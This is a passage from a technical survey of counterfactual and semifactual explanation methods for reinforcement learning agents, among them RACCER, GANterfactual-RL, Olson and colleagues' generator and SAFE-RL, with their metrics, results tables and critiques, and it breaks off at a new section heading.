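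Wachter and colleagues applied this template to loan applicants; here, a policy replaces the bank's model. The hard part is deciding what the distance $d$ should measure.

### Measures inherited from classifiers

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, use three measures that are standard for classifiers. Validity checks that the agent does choose the alternative action:

$$V(s', a') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s') = a' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

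Averaging this over many proposed states gives the share that are valid. Proximity adds up the changes to all features, scaled here so that the largest possible total is 1:

$$\text{proximity}(s, s') = 1 - \lVert s - s' \rVert_1$$

Sparsity is the share of the $m$ features that differ at all, however slightly:

$$\text{sparsity}(s, s') = \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{m}$$

A good counterfactual state has high proximity and a low sparsity score.

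The objection in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's actions come in sequences applies to these measures. In chess, adding a rook to a position changes only one square, but no sequence of moves leads to the new position because the number of pieces never increases. Conversely, every car's coordinates on a motorway change after a single action, so a feature count would treat the new state as distant even though it is only one action away.

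### RACCER's measures

RACCER is a search method that Gajcin and Dusparic designed around this problem. It looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from $s$ to a counterfactual state, and scores the sequence instead of the difference in features. Reachability is the number of actions, cost-efficiency is the total reward collected along the way, and stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent will choose $a'$ once the sequence is over:

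$$R(s, A) = \text{len}(A)$$

$$C(s, A) = \text{rew}(s, A)$$

$$S(s, A, a') = P\big[\pi(s') = a' \mid s' = A(s)\big]$$

The last measure is a probability because chance events during the sequence can lead to different states. The first two depend only on the environment, while stochastic certainty depends on both the environment and the policy. RACCER then minimises a weighted sum, considering only valid states:

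$$L(s, A, a') = \alpha R(s, A) + \beta C(s, A) + \gamma\,\big(1 - S(s, A, a')\big)$$

This works with positive weights only if $C$ is a cost, meaning the reward with its sign reversed. Otherwise the search would favor the path with the lowest reward.

Stochastic GridWorld, one of RACCER's test tasks, is a convenient example. An agent on a 5 by 5 grid must shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls stand in the middle column and can grow back there after the agent chops them down. Suppose the agent is in row 2, just left of the middle column. The dragon is on the right in row 3, behind a tree, and never moves. Row 2 is clear. The agent moves up to row 3, and somebody asks why it did not shoot.

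Suppose nine features describe the state: the agent's row and column, the dragon's row and column, and the contents of the five middle squares. In one counterfactual state, the dragon is in row 2. In another, the agent is in row 3 and the tree is gone. Reaching this second state takes two actions, "up" and "chop". Suppose the agent shoots after these two actions in 90% of runs, and in the rest something has already grown back. The agent loses one point per action, and all three weights are 1.

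| | Dragon in row 2 | Agent in row 3, tree gone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Sparsity | 1/9, or 0.11 | 2/9, or 0.22 |
| Actions needed | No sequence works | 2 |
| Cost | None defined | 2 |
| Stochastic certainty | None defined | 0.9 |
| Loss | None defined | 2 + 2 + 0.1 = 4.1 |

A search by sparsity returns the first state, and RACCER returns the second. With raw counts and equal weights, no gain in certainty can offset an extra action. A path of three actions with a certainty of 1 would have a loss of 6, so RACCER would still choose the shorter, riskier path. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops RACCER further, rescales path length to lie between 0 and 1.

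Which state explains more depends on what the questioner wants. Someone who wants the agent to shoot learns more from the second, because it comes with instructions. The first is clearer for someone who wants to know what the decision to shoot depends on, because it changes only one thing, while the second changes two and leaves open whether both were necessary.

Gajcin gives another reason to insist on reachability. Raising a loan applicant's level of education without raising their age may describe an impossible person, and a classifier can't detect this. If a search only takes moves that the simulator allows, the simulator enforces such rules automatically. This rules out impossible states, but also many ordinary ones. If the dragon's position varies from game to game, the agent has often encountered a dragon in row 2, and its response there is as trustworthy as any other. The worry about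 unfamiliar states applies to boards that no game could produce, and a board that can't be reached from $s$ may still occur in other games.

### The tree search

RACCER needs to query the policy and to run the environment from any chosen state, but it does not need the network's weights. It builds a tree with the actual state at the root, a node for each further state and an edge for each action. In every round it walks down from the root to pick a node to extend. At each node $n$ on the way it takes the action that maximises

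$$\bar{v}(n, a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n, a)}}$$

Here $\bar{v}(n,a)$ is the average score of the states that action $a$ has led to, where a lower loss means a higher score. $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times the search took $a$ there. The first term favours paths with high average scores, the second favours paths the search has seldom tried, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

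The search then tries every action from the chosen node, samples from each action's possible outcomes, and adds the resulting states to the tree. It scores each new state by rerunning the whole action sequence from the root several times, and passes the scores back up the tree. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the state with the lowest loss among those in which the agent chooses $a'$.

In the thesis, Gajcin used 300 rounds, ten simulations per sequence and paths of up to five actions. Ten simulations give only a rough estimate of certainty, so a sequence that works 90% of the time will often score 0.8 or 1.0.

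### How well RACCER searches

Gajcin and Dusparic first tested RACCER in Stochastic GridWorld and chess. Its counterfactual states took fewer moves to reach than those from baselines that optimised feature-based measures, and more often produced the intended action. A later version of the paper replaced chess with Frozen Lake, a gridworld with slippery squares, and compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network that redraws a state directly, without modelling the moves needed to reach the new state. In a user study, people who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's actions somewhat better. The table gives the computational results for fully trained agents.

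| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Scaled path length (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 1 − stochastic certainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

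Much of RACCER's lead follows from its design. It discards invalid states and can only produce states that the game's rules allow, so perfect scores for validity and realism are guaranteed. The last two rows measure what RACCER optimises, and any state not found in a search of the agent's possible moves automatically received the worst score, 1. The sparsity result is more surprising, because RACCER does not optimise sparsity. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that GANterfactual-RL scores poorly here because it was designed for images. RACCER was also compared only with other approximate methods, not with the exact nearest states that a full listing of GridWorld would give.

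In GridWorld, RACCER failed to answer 123 of 500 questions, and in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the alternative action. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent never has a reason to go left. The other 43 failures are 8.6% of the questions. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 failures were of this kind, and the other 5 are 1.25% of the 400 questions (the paper prints 0.0125%). When RACCER finds nothing, then, the agent may never take the action in any state, like the Pac-Man agent that always turns left. But a failed search cannot establish this, since a suitable state might lie just beyond its range.

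### Searching the past as well as the future

Every state the tree search returns lies in the future. The question was why the agent did not shoot just now, and the answer describes a situation two moves later. Gajcin calls these forward counterfactuals and adds backward ones, which start from a state several moves earlier and show where the agent would be now if it had acted differently or if chance events had turned out differently. Other methods present the action sequence itself as the explanation.

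The thesis also changes the loss. It replaces cost-efficiency with a measure called fidelity, the average probability that the agent would itself choose the actions on the path. For agents that learn action-values, Gajcin converts those values into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{b} \exp Q(s,b)}$$

For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, the number measures how highly the agent values its actions, not how often it takes them. Fidelity here is therefore narrower than the fidelity XRL-Bench measures.

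Two new versions, RACCER-Advance for the future and RACCER-Rewind for the past, replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm. It recombines and mutates a population of 24 action sequences over 25 generations. It scores them separately on path length, fidelity and certainty, which removes the need to choose weights. It then returns the Pareto front, which is every valid state that no other beats on all three measures.

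In GridWorld and Frozen Lake, the evolutionary versions took 3 to 7 seconds per question, while the tree search took 27 to 44. In two larger simulators, one for motorway driving and one for growing tomatoes, the tree search needed about an hour for a single counterfactual, so Gajcin left it out. The evolutionary versions needed about a minute and a half in the tomato simulator and around eight minutes in the motorway one, mostly because the simulators are slow. In the tomato simulator, they found counterfactuals for only about a third of the questions.

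The tree search still found the nearest states, on average just under two actions away. In the two gridworlds, fewer than 5% of GANterfactual-RL's states were reachable within the search range. Certainty for all versions of RACCER was between 0.50 and 0.62 in the gridworlds, so repeating the same actions often failed to produce the intended choice. On the farm it was below 0.3 because of the weather.

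Fidelity never rose above 0.32. Gajcin does not find this surprising, since reaching a state where the agent acts differently often requires moves the agent rates as poor. Low fidelity also means that many of these states, though reachable, lie off the agent's usual path, where Witty and colleagues found that agents can behave erratically.

Gajcin also tested the methods on agents that had received only a tenth of the normal training. RACCER answered at least about as many questions as it had for normally trained agents. The share of questions GANterfactual-RL answered fell from 69% to 20% in Frozen Lake but rose from 18% to 22% in GridWorld. This comparison is relevant to debugging partly trained agents, though two small tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

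### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes an altered state in which the agent's decision stays the same, such as "even if the ghost were further away, the agent would still turn left". A semifactual search looks for a state that is as different as possible without changing the action, whereas a counterfactual search looks for the nearest state with a different action. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) introduced SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind, which they describe as the first algorithms to generate semifactual explanations for reinforcement learning agents. SGRL-Advance searches forwards and SGRL-Rewind searches backwards, both using the same evolutionary search as RACCER's later versions.

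In the 2024 paper, a semifactual is valid if the agent takes the same action as before. The thesis requires only that the agent still does not take the alternative action, $\pi(s') \neq a'$. Under this condition, a state in which Pac-Man turns back would be a valid answer to "why not right?", although it would not support the claim that the agent would still turn left.

Validity alone admits dull answers, such as a state with the ghost even closer. The thesis therefore adds two measures to path length and fidelity. Stochastic uncertainty is the probability that the same path ends with the agent choosing $a'$ after all. A high value means that the agent kept to its decision in a region where it often changes its mind, which makes the "even if" more impressive. Exceptionality is meant to favour surprising events. It averages the probability of each transition along the path $T$:

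$$E(s, T) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(s_i, a_i) \in T} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

A low value means unlikely events happened. However, in both the paper and the thesis, the printed objective is to minimise $1 - E$, which would favour likely events. Either the formula contains an error or the search does the opposite of what the text describes.

Gajcin and colleagues compared the two algorithms with S-GEN, a method made for classifiers, in the same two gridworlds. In Frozen Lake, the two algorithms found a semifactual for every question, while S-GEN found one for 80% of questions. In GridWorld, the figures were 87% and 83%. The two algorithms' paths were slightly shorter and more consistent with the policy, but S-GEN did better on stochastic uncertainty in GridWorld. S-GEN produces a state without a path, so the researchers had to search for a path afterwards, and S-GEN's path scores depend partly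 on how well that search worked.

Semifactuals can mislead where counterfactuals do not. The sentence about the ghost is equally true of the agent that avoids ghosts and the agent that always turns left. Psychologists McCloy and Byrne, cited by Gajcin and colleagues, also found that semifactuals make an outcome seem more inevitable and more correct, which is a reason for caution if the agent's decision was a mistake. Semifactuals are most useful alongside a counterfactual. If the agent still turns left with the ghost four cells away but turns right with it six cells away, the two statements together show that its decision changes somewhere between those distances.

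### Four generators on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* collects GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER in a software library called EARL. A self-adaptive system adjusts its own behaviour as conditions change. The paper's example is CitiBikes, a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five stations and 38 features such as bike counts, weather and shortages. At each step the agent picks a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. It receives a large penalty for shortages and a tiny one for each bike moved.

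The researchers chose 100 states in which the agent's best and worst actions differed greatly in value. For each one, they used each method to look for a state in which the agent would take any action other than its original one.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Time per answer | Under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
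| Proximity | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers per question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GANterfactual-RL is fast once trained, but the training takes more than half a day, and RACCER does not need it. Of the states GANterfactual-RL generated, 18% broke at least one of three basic rules, such as the rule that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for. The tree search changed far fewer features than the other methods. According to the paper's text, the tree search also had the best proximity, but in the paper's table it has the lowest, and the differences are too small to matter.

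The high success rate is less impressive because any other action counted, so sending seven bikes instead of eight would apparently have been enough. A manager who asks "why didn't you send bikes to station 3?" has a particular action in mind, and it is harder to find a state in which the agent takes that action. The thesis, which used the same simulation, concluded that these methods struggle when there are many possible actions. Even the tree search, whose answers were the sparsest of the four, changed 31% of the 38 features. That is about 12 differences, and a reader can't tell from such a list which ones mattered.

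### Many answers to one question

A more basic objection is that a decision usually has many counterfactual states, and the choice of which to present affects how people see the agent. The Pac-Man agent might turn right if the ghost were gone, if it were two cells further away, or if the pill were worth much more. The agent looks cautious if the explanation mentions only the ghost, and greedy if it mentions only the pill. Both explanations pass the validity test, so checking them against the policy does not reveal the bias. In the original RACCER, the choice depends on the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and Gajcin concedes that it is unclear how to set them.

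The usual response is to offer several different counterfactuals. Gajcin's example is a farming system that has applied a lot of water. One counterfactual could be that it would have used less in rainier weather, and another that it would have used less on a cooler day. Together they show that the decision depends on both rainfall and temperature. The evolutionary versions of RACCER return 8 to 10 counterfactual states per question in Frozen Lake and about 3 in GridWorld.

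This reply only partly answers the objection. The sets shrink as tasks get larger, to fewer than 2 states per question on the farm and exactly one in the bike-sharing system, where the objection still applies in full. The algorithm also selects states that vary in path length, fidelity and certainty, but two states can differ in all three while pointing to the same cause. A set in which each state changed a different responsible feature, such as the ghost in one and the pill in another, would answer the objection better. In a small gridworld, an experimenter can avoid the problem by listing every state in which the agent takes the alternative action and counting how many differ from the actual state only in the ghost's position.

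People also have limited patience for sets of explanations, so when Gajcin and colleagues tested semifactuals on participants, they showed each person one explanation drawn at random from the set.

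## Generating altered game screens

RACCER can take minutes to answer one question because it has to run the game many times. A generator is a neural network that draws the altered screen directly, usually in a fraction of a second. It has to learn from recorded play what the game's screens look like and which screens go with which action, and it can get either wrong.

### Why pixels are hard

An Atari agent that receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels takes in 28,224 numbers. If a search may change any of them, the nearest input that leads to a different action usually differs from the original in many pixels, each by an amount too small to see. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that minor changes of this kind easily mislead agents that act on images. At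 the junction, a faint pattern spread over the screen might make the Pac-Man agent turn right with the ghost still in the corridor. That screen would be valid and very close to the original, but it would not explain how ghosts or pills affect the agent's choice.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues warn against judging a picture by how likely it makes the alternative action, because that probability can be high even for an adversarial example or a picture that clearly did not come from the game.

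A useful generator must produce screens that the game could plausibly show. Methods made for photographs struggle with this. In an earlier paper, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) point out that pasting in a patch from another image, or filling in a blank region, easily breaks the rules of a game. They also tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for absent features whose presence would change the output. Even after they searched extensively over its settings, it returned either the original Atari screen or one covered in "snow".

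Using a recorded screen instead of generating one ensures that it is realistic. For comparison with their own method, Olson and colleagues recorded 25 million steps of play and retrieved the state most similar to the original in which the agent acted differently, judging similarity by the activity inside the agent's network. Many of the retrieved screens were very different from the original. Sometimes many enemies had appeared or vanished, or the game had restarted, so someone comparing the two screens couldn't tell which difference mattered to the agent's action.

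### Olson and colleagues' generator

Olson and colleagues split the agent's network into two parts. The first part, $A$, turns the screen $s$ into 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The second part, the final layer, turns $z$ into a probability for each action, written $\pi(z)$. They then train several more networks on recorded play without changing the agent.

An encoder $E$ compresses the screen into a code of only 16 numbers. A generator $G$ redraws the screen from this code and the action probabilities, and training minimises the average difference between the drawing and the original:

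$$L_{AE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(E(s), \pi(z)) - s \rVert_2^2$$

With this loss alone, the generator would ignore the action probabilities, because the code already contains what it needs to redraw the screen. Changing the probabilities would then leave the picture as it was. To prevent this, a third network, the discriminator $D$, learns to predict the action probabilities from the code, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible:

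$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(z) \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,[H(D(E(s)))]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. At the junction, the code can keep the layout of the maze but has to drop the ghost in the corridor, because the discriminator could use the ghost to predict that the agent will turn left. The generator then needs the high probability of "left" to redraw the ghost, and should draw an empty corridor if it receives a high probability of "right" instead. For the agent that always turns left, the ghost doesn't help predict the action, so the code can keep it and it should stay in the picture.

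The weight $\lambda$ controls how thoroughly the encoder removes this information. If it is too low, the pictures hardly change, and if it is too high, they become distorted. Olson and colleagues used 50 for most agents but 100 for one test agent, so that the changes would be easy to see. The amount of change in a picture therefore depends partly on the researchers' settings and does not directly measure how close the agent was to acting differently.

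The generator also needs a realistic set of action probabilities. Setting "right" to 100% could produce an odd picture, because the agent may never be that certain. Olson and colleagues instead change $z$ and let the agent's final layer compute the probabilities. Most combinations of the 256 numbers in $z$ never occur inside the agent, so they first train a Wasserstein autoencoder. This is a pair of networks that maps $z$ to a space of 128 numbers and back, with nearby points in that space corresponding to similar states. The agent scored as well as before when they ran it on the mapped-back version of $z$, so the mapping had lost little of importance.

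With $E_w$ and $D_w$ for the two halves of the autoencoder, the search for a new point $z_w$ is

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the new point close to the original, and the second lowers the loss as the alternative action $a'$ becomes more likely. After the search, the agent's final layer turns $D_w(z_w^*)$ into new action probabilities, and the generator produces a screen from these probabilities and the original code.

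This procedure does not feed the finished picture back to the agent. The search makes $a'$ more likely given the altered internal state, but the picture may produce a different internal state in the agent. The generator has also learned only which objects tend to appear when the agent favours an action. If pills and ghosts usually appear together in the agent's experience, the generator may redraw both even though only the ghost affects the turn.

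### What the pictures showed

Some of the pictures are easy to interpret. In Q*bert, a character hops between cubes to change their colour. One picture shows the cube to the upper right already coloured, and the agent would then hop to the upper left. A Seaquest picture adds an enemy on the left, and the agent would turn round and fire. A less successful Seaquest picture contains two submarines, although the game only ever has one.

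Small objects such as bullets are especially difficult because they cover so few pixels that a network can leave them out and still reproduce the rest of the screen almost perfectly. Olson and colleagues ignored errors of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 so that small errors in thousands of background pixels would not outweigh one missing bullet. This reduced the problem, but bullets still occasionally disappeared.

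To measure realism, the researchers asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The average was 4.97 for real screens, 4.00 for generated ones, and 1.93 for screens from a simplified version without the encoder, discriminator and autoencoder. The researchers reported no statistically significant difference between real and generated screens, but this doesn't show that they looked equally real, since their average ratings differed by almost a point.

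The autoencoder may not be necessary. In one variant, Olson and colleagues skipped it and edited the action probabilities by hand, raising the alternative action's probability just above the original action's. They judged the resulting pictures to be as good as those from the full method, with small but meaningful changes. They kept the autoencoder because the agent might never produce the hand-edited probabilities.

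### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. Olson and colleagues planted a flaw in one agent by masking the part of the screen that contains the ship. They needed a flaw that people would not notice by watching the agent play, and several other ideas failed. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. An agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well.

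The ship-blind agent needed 160 million training steps to score about as well as the normal agent. In every picture the generator made for it, the ship stayed where it was. The retrieved real screens often showed the ship somewhere else, which hid the agent's flaw.

This is a good test of whether a method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged, but not of whether the other changes in a picture would make the agent act differently. A generator could pass by never moving the ship for any agent, so the comparison with the normal agent is essential. The ship did sometimes move in the pictures generated for that agent.

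### Translating one action into another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, adapted a technique for turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They group recorded screens by the action the agent chose, so that every screen in which it went left belongs to one group, or domain, and every screen in which it went right belongs to another:

$$A_i = \{ s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \}$$

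Answering "why not right?" then means translating a "left" screen into a "right" screen. The network that does this is StarGAN, which can translate between any number of domains. It has a generator $G(s, a')$, which receives the original screen and the alternative action, and a discriminator with two outputs. One of these, $D_{src}$, scores how real a screen looks. The other, $D_{cls}$, estimates which action the agent would choose. Leaving out a term that stabilises training, the adversarial part is

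$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\,[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}\,[D_{src}(G(s,a'))]$$

The discriminator learns to make this difference large, and the generator learns to make it small by drawing screens that look real. The discriminator also learns to label recorded screens with the agent's actual choices. The generator's full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\, \mathbb{E}\,[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))] + \lambda_{rec}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'), a) \rVert_1$$

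The second term is low if the discriminator labels the drawn screen with the alternative action. The third translates the drawn screen back to the original action $a$ and compares the result with the original screen. If the generator had rearranged the pills when changing the action to "right", it would have trouble restoring them when translating back. This loss penalises changes that the generator cannot undo. It does not penalise irrelevant changes that the generator can undo, so Huber and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as forcing the generator to change only what is relevant to the choice.

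The method needs only recorded screens and the agent's choices, so it works without the agent's weights. However, the generator learns to satisfy $D_{cls}$, a surrogate model of the agent, and never receives the agent's own response to a generated screen. Any error in the surrogate can therefore become an error in the explanation.

### Cleaning the recorded games

Recorded play is poor training material for such a network because consecutive frames are nearly identical, a good agent takes the same few routes in game after game, and some actions are much rarer than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent take a random action 20% of the time so that it would reach more varied states, and left out the states in which the action was random. They then removed duplicates and surplus examples of the common actions.

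The researchers started with 400,000 states per agent. After cleaning, two of their Pac-Man agents had more than 230,000 each, but a third had only 40,580. To measure the benefit of cleaning, they also trained a generator on uncleaned data for one agent. It had a validity of 0.45 and left half of the pixel values unchanged, compared with 0.59 and 73% for the generator trained on cleaned data. They took the test set for both generators from the cleaned data, which gave the second generator an advantage because the test set resembled its training data.

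### Three Pac-Man agents with different goals

For Ms. Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different goals instead of planting a flaw. Eating a power pill in this game temporarily turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for a large bonus. The "blue-ghost" agent trained on the normal score. The "power-pill" agent received rewards only for eating power pills, and the "fear-ghost" agent received one point for every step it survived.

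The researchers' records of play help to show whether the agents learned these goals. The fear-ghost agent clearly learned to stay alive, since it survived for 6,490 steps on average, compared with about 700 for the other two, and had the lowest score. The evidence that the other two agents pursue different goals from each other is weaker. They survived for almost the same time, and the blue-ghost agent's higher score, 2,036 against 1,488, is consistent with its intended goal but doesn't prove that the agent learned it.

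### How often the agent switches

Huber and colleagues tested both generators on these three agents and on the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier work. The last two columns of the table give the share of pixel values left unchanged, so higher numbers are better.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged, Olson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
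| Pac-Man, blue-ghost | 0.59 | 0.28 | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, power-pill | 0.49 | 0.20 | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, fear-ghost | 0.46 | 0.20 | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, ship-blind | 0.53 | 0.17 | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL did better throughout. The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent's response would match the request by chance about 20% or 17% of the time, respectively. Olson's method scores close to chance for every agent except the blue-ghost one. Its pictures could still help people find the planted flaw, since that only requires the ship to stay in place. Huber and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

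The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Olson's method, because Huber and colleagues kept its original training settings for Pac-Man, even though the agents and graphics differed from those in the original experiments. Proximity is nearly the same for both methods, between 0.992 and 0.998, because moving a small ghost across a large screen barely changes an average over all pixels.

Even for GANterfactual-RL, between 30% and 54% of the pictures failed to make the agent switch to the intended action. For the Pac-Man agents, about half failed. A viewer might be told that the agent would go right on a given screen when it actually does something else. Running the agent on each picture and discarding the ones that fail, as RACCER does, would prevent this and takes little compute. Many questions would then go unanswered, but that is better than giving false explanations.

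### Four copies of one frame

These validity figures have another problem. The agents take four successive frames as input, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one, so Huber and colleagues tested each picture by giving the agent four copies of it. Nothing moves between the copies, so the agent cannot tell whether a ghost in the corridor is approaching or leaving.

They drew only one frame because the latest frame usually influences the agent's choice the most, and because people need to see an ordinary colour screen. But an agent may change its action simply because nothing is moving. This may account for some of the successes in the table, and some of the failures. A simple control would be to copy the unaltered frame four times and count how often the agent still chooses its original action. Without that number, we can't separate the effect of the altered frame from the effect of stopping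 the game.

### SAFE-RL

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, designed a generator that draws all four frames, so the altered input can contain motion. It also receives a saliency map $m$, with values between 0 and 1. Two of its losses address weaknesses of GANterfactual-RL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$$

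The first loss uses the agent's own probability for the alternative action, whereas GANterfactual-RL uses a surrogate's estimate. The second loss multiplies each pixel's change by how unimportant that pixel is in the saliency map, so it penalizes changes outside the salient regions. Another loss trains the generator to predict the altered screen's saliency map. Making the maps requires access to the agent's weights.

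Samadi and colleagues ran all three methods on two driving simulations and three Atari games, using agents trained with three different algorithms in each. The table gives the range of validity across the three agents.

| Environment | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | Training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
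| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

SAFE-RL is clearly the best of the three in the driving simulations and Pong, but in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, around half or more of its pictures fail.

Olson's method has the highest validity in those two games, which seems to contradict Huber and colleagues' results. However, Samadi and colleagues found that it was drawing the same scenes repeatedly. If a generator has learned one stock screen for each action, it can produce a screen on which the agent goes right whatever the original looked like. Such screens are perfectly valid but useless for explaining why the agent didn't go right on the original. The pixel counts support this account. Olson's method changed over 90% of the pixels in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with about 73% for GANterfactual-RL and 56% for SAFE-RL.

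GANterfactual-RL's validity in Space Invaders was also much lower here than in Huber and colleagues' own tests, which used different agents and training data. A validity figure for a generator is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the agent used in the test.

One GANterfactual-RL result for the roundabout resembles an adversarial example. The method changed every pixel for one agent, but on average by only about one-sixtieth as much as SAFE-RL did, and the agent switched actions 82% of the time. Invisible noise may not fully explain the switches, since the published samples also show vehicles fading out or leaving the road.

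Samadi and colleagues tested the two new components on one highway agent. Without either, validity was 77% and the generator changed 78% of the pixels. Penalising changes outside the salient regions reduced the share of pixels changed to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. Predicting the new saliency map raised validity to 95% but didn't much reduce the share of pixels changed. With both, validity reached 100% and the generator changed 58% of the pixels.

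SAFE-RL relies on saliency maps, which Atrey and colleagues showed can mislead people about what an agent responds to. If the map misses an object that matters, the training loss still penalises changes to that object. Because the loss favours pictures that alter only salient objects, such pictures do not confirm that the map is right.

The pictures are often sensible. For example, when a highway agent had chosen to accelerate, SAFE-RL surrounded its car with other vehicles to make it slow down. Samadi and colleagues conclude from a set of such pictures that the agent's policy is rational. The pictures don't establish this, because a generator trained to draw plausible traffic will tend to produce a plausible reason for slowing down if one exists, and the agent might also slow down for a silly reason that the generator never drew.

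Training directly against the agent also makes adversarial examples more likely. The generator can lower its loss with any pattern that pushes the agent towards $a'$, including a faint one hidden beneath a visible change. In Pong, for example, SAFE-RL drew a ball closer to the agent's paddle, and the agent switched from moving down to moving up. A viewer will assume that the ball caused the switch. An experimenter could check this by using a tool such as HackAtari to place a ball there in the game and running the agent again. If the agent still moved down, it must have been responding to something else in the picture. None of the three papers on these generators includes such a test.

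### Diffusion models and reverse world models

Researchers now usually make counterfactual images for image classifiers with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the shift to better images and more stable training. Researchers steer the noise removal towards the class they want, while what the model has learned about ordinary images keeps the result plausible.

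*FiRe* (2026) describes two ways to alter an image with a diffusion model. DiME adds noise to the original image and uses the classifier's gradients to steer each step of its removal. The results are realistic, but the method takes a lot of computation because the classifier needs a clean image at every step, and producing one requires another run of noise removal. ACE starts with an adversarial example and uses the diffusion model to turn its invisible changes into meaningful ones. This suits Atari screens, where adversarial examples are easy to find but don't explain the agent's decisions.

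In principle, the agent's policy could replace the classifier. Nobody seems to have published such a generator for an agent yet, so there are no validity figures to compare with those above. Besides producing better pictures, the model would have to preserve objects a few pixels wide and draw four frames that are consistent with each other.

Two recent methods use learned models of the game instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model, a network that generates states that could have come before the current one. The method searches for an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen the action the user wanted. It is meant for people who cannot retrain the agent but may be able to change its surroundings.

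*Look Back* (2026) trains a diffusion model on Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The model generates images of how a recorded game would have continued if the dinosaur had acted differently, and an agent can then learn from these generated games. The images show the results of a different action but don't explain what would have made the agent choose it.

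## Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

The other experiment at the Pac-Man junction leaves the ghost in place and makes the agent turn right. Many explanation methods use this kind of experiment. They start from the actual state, force the alternative action, let some policy choose the later actions, and compare the resulting events and return with what actually happened. This requires a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, that can start from any state.

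### A goal five steps away

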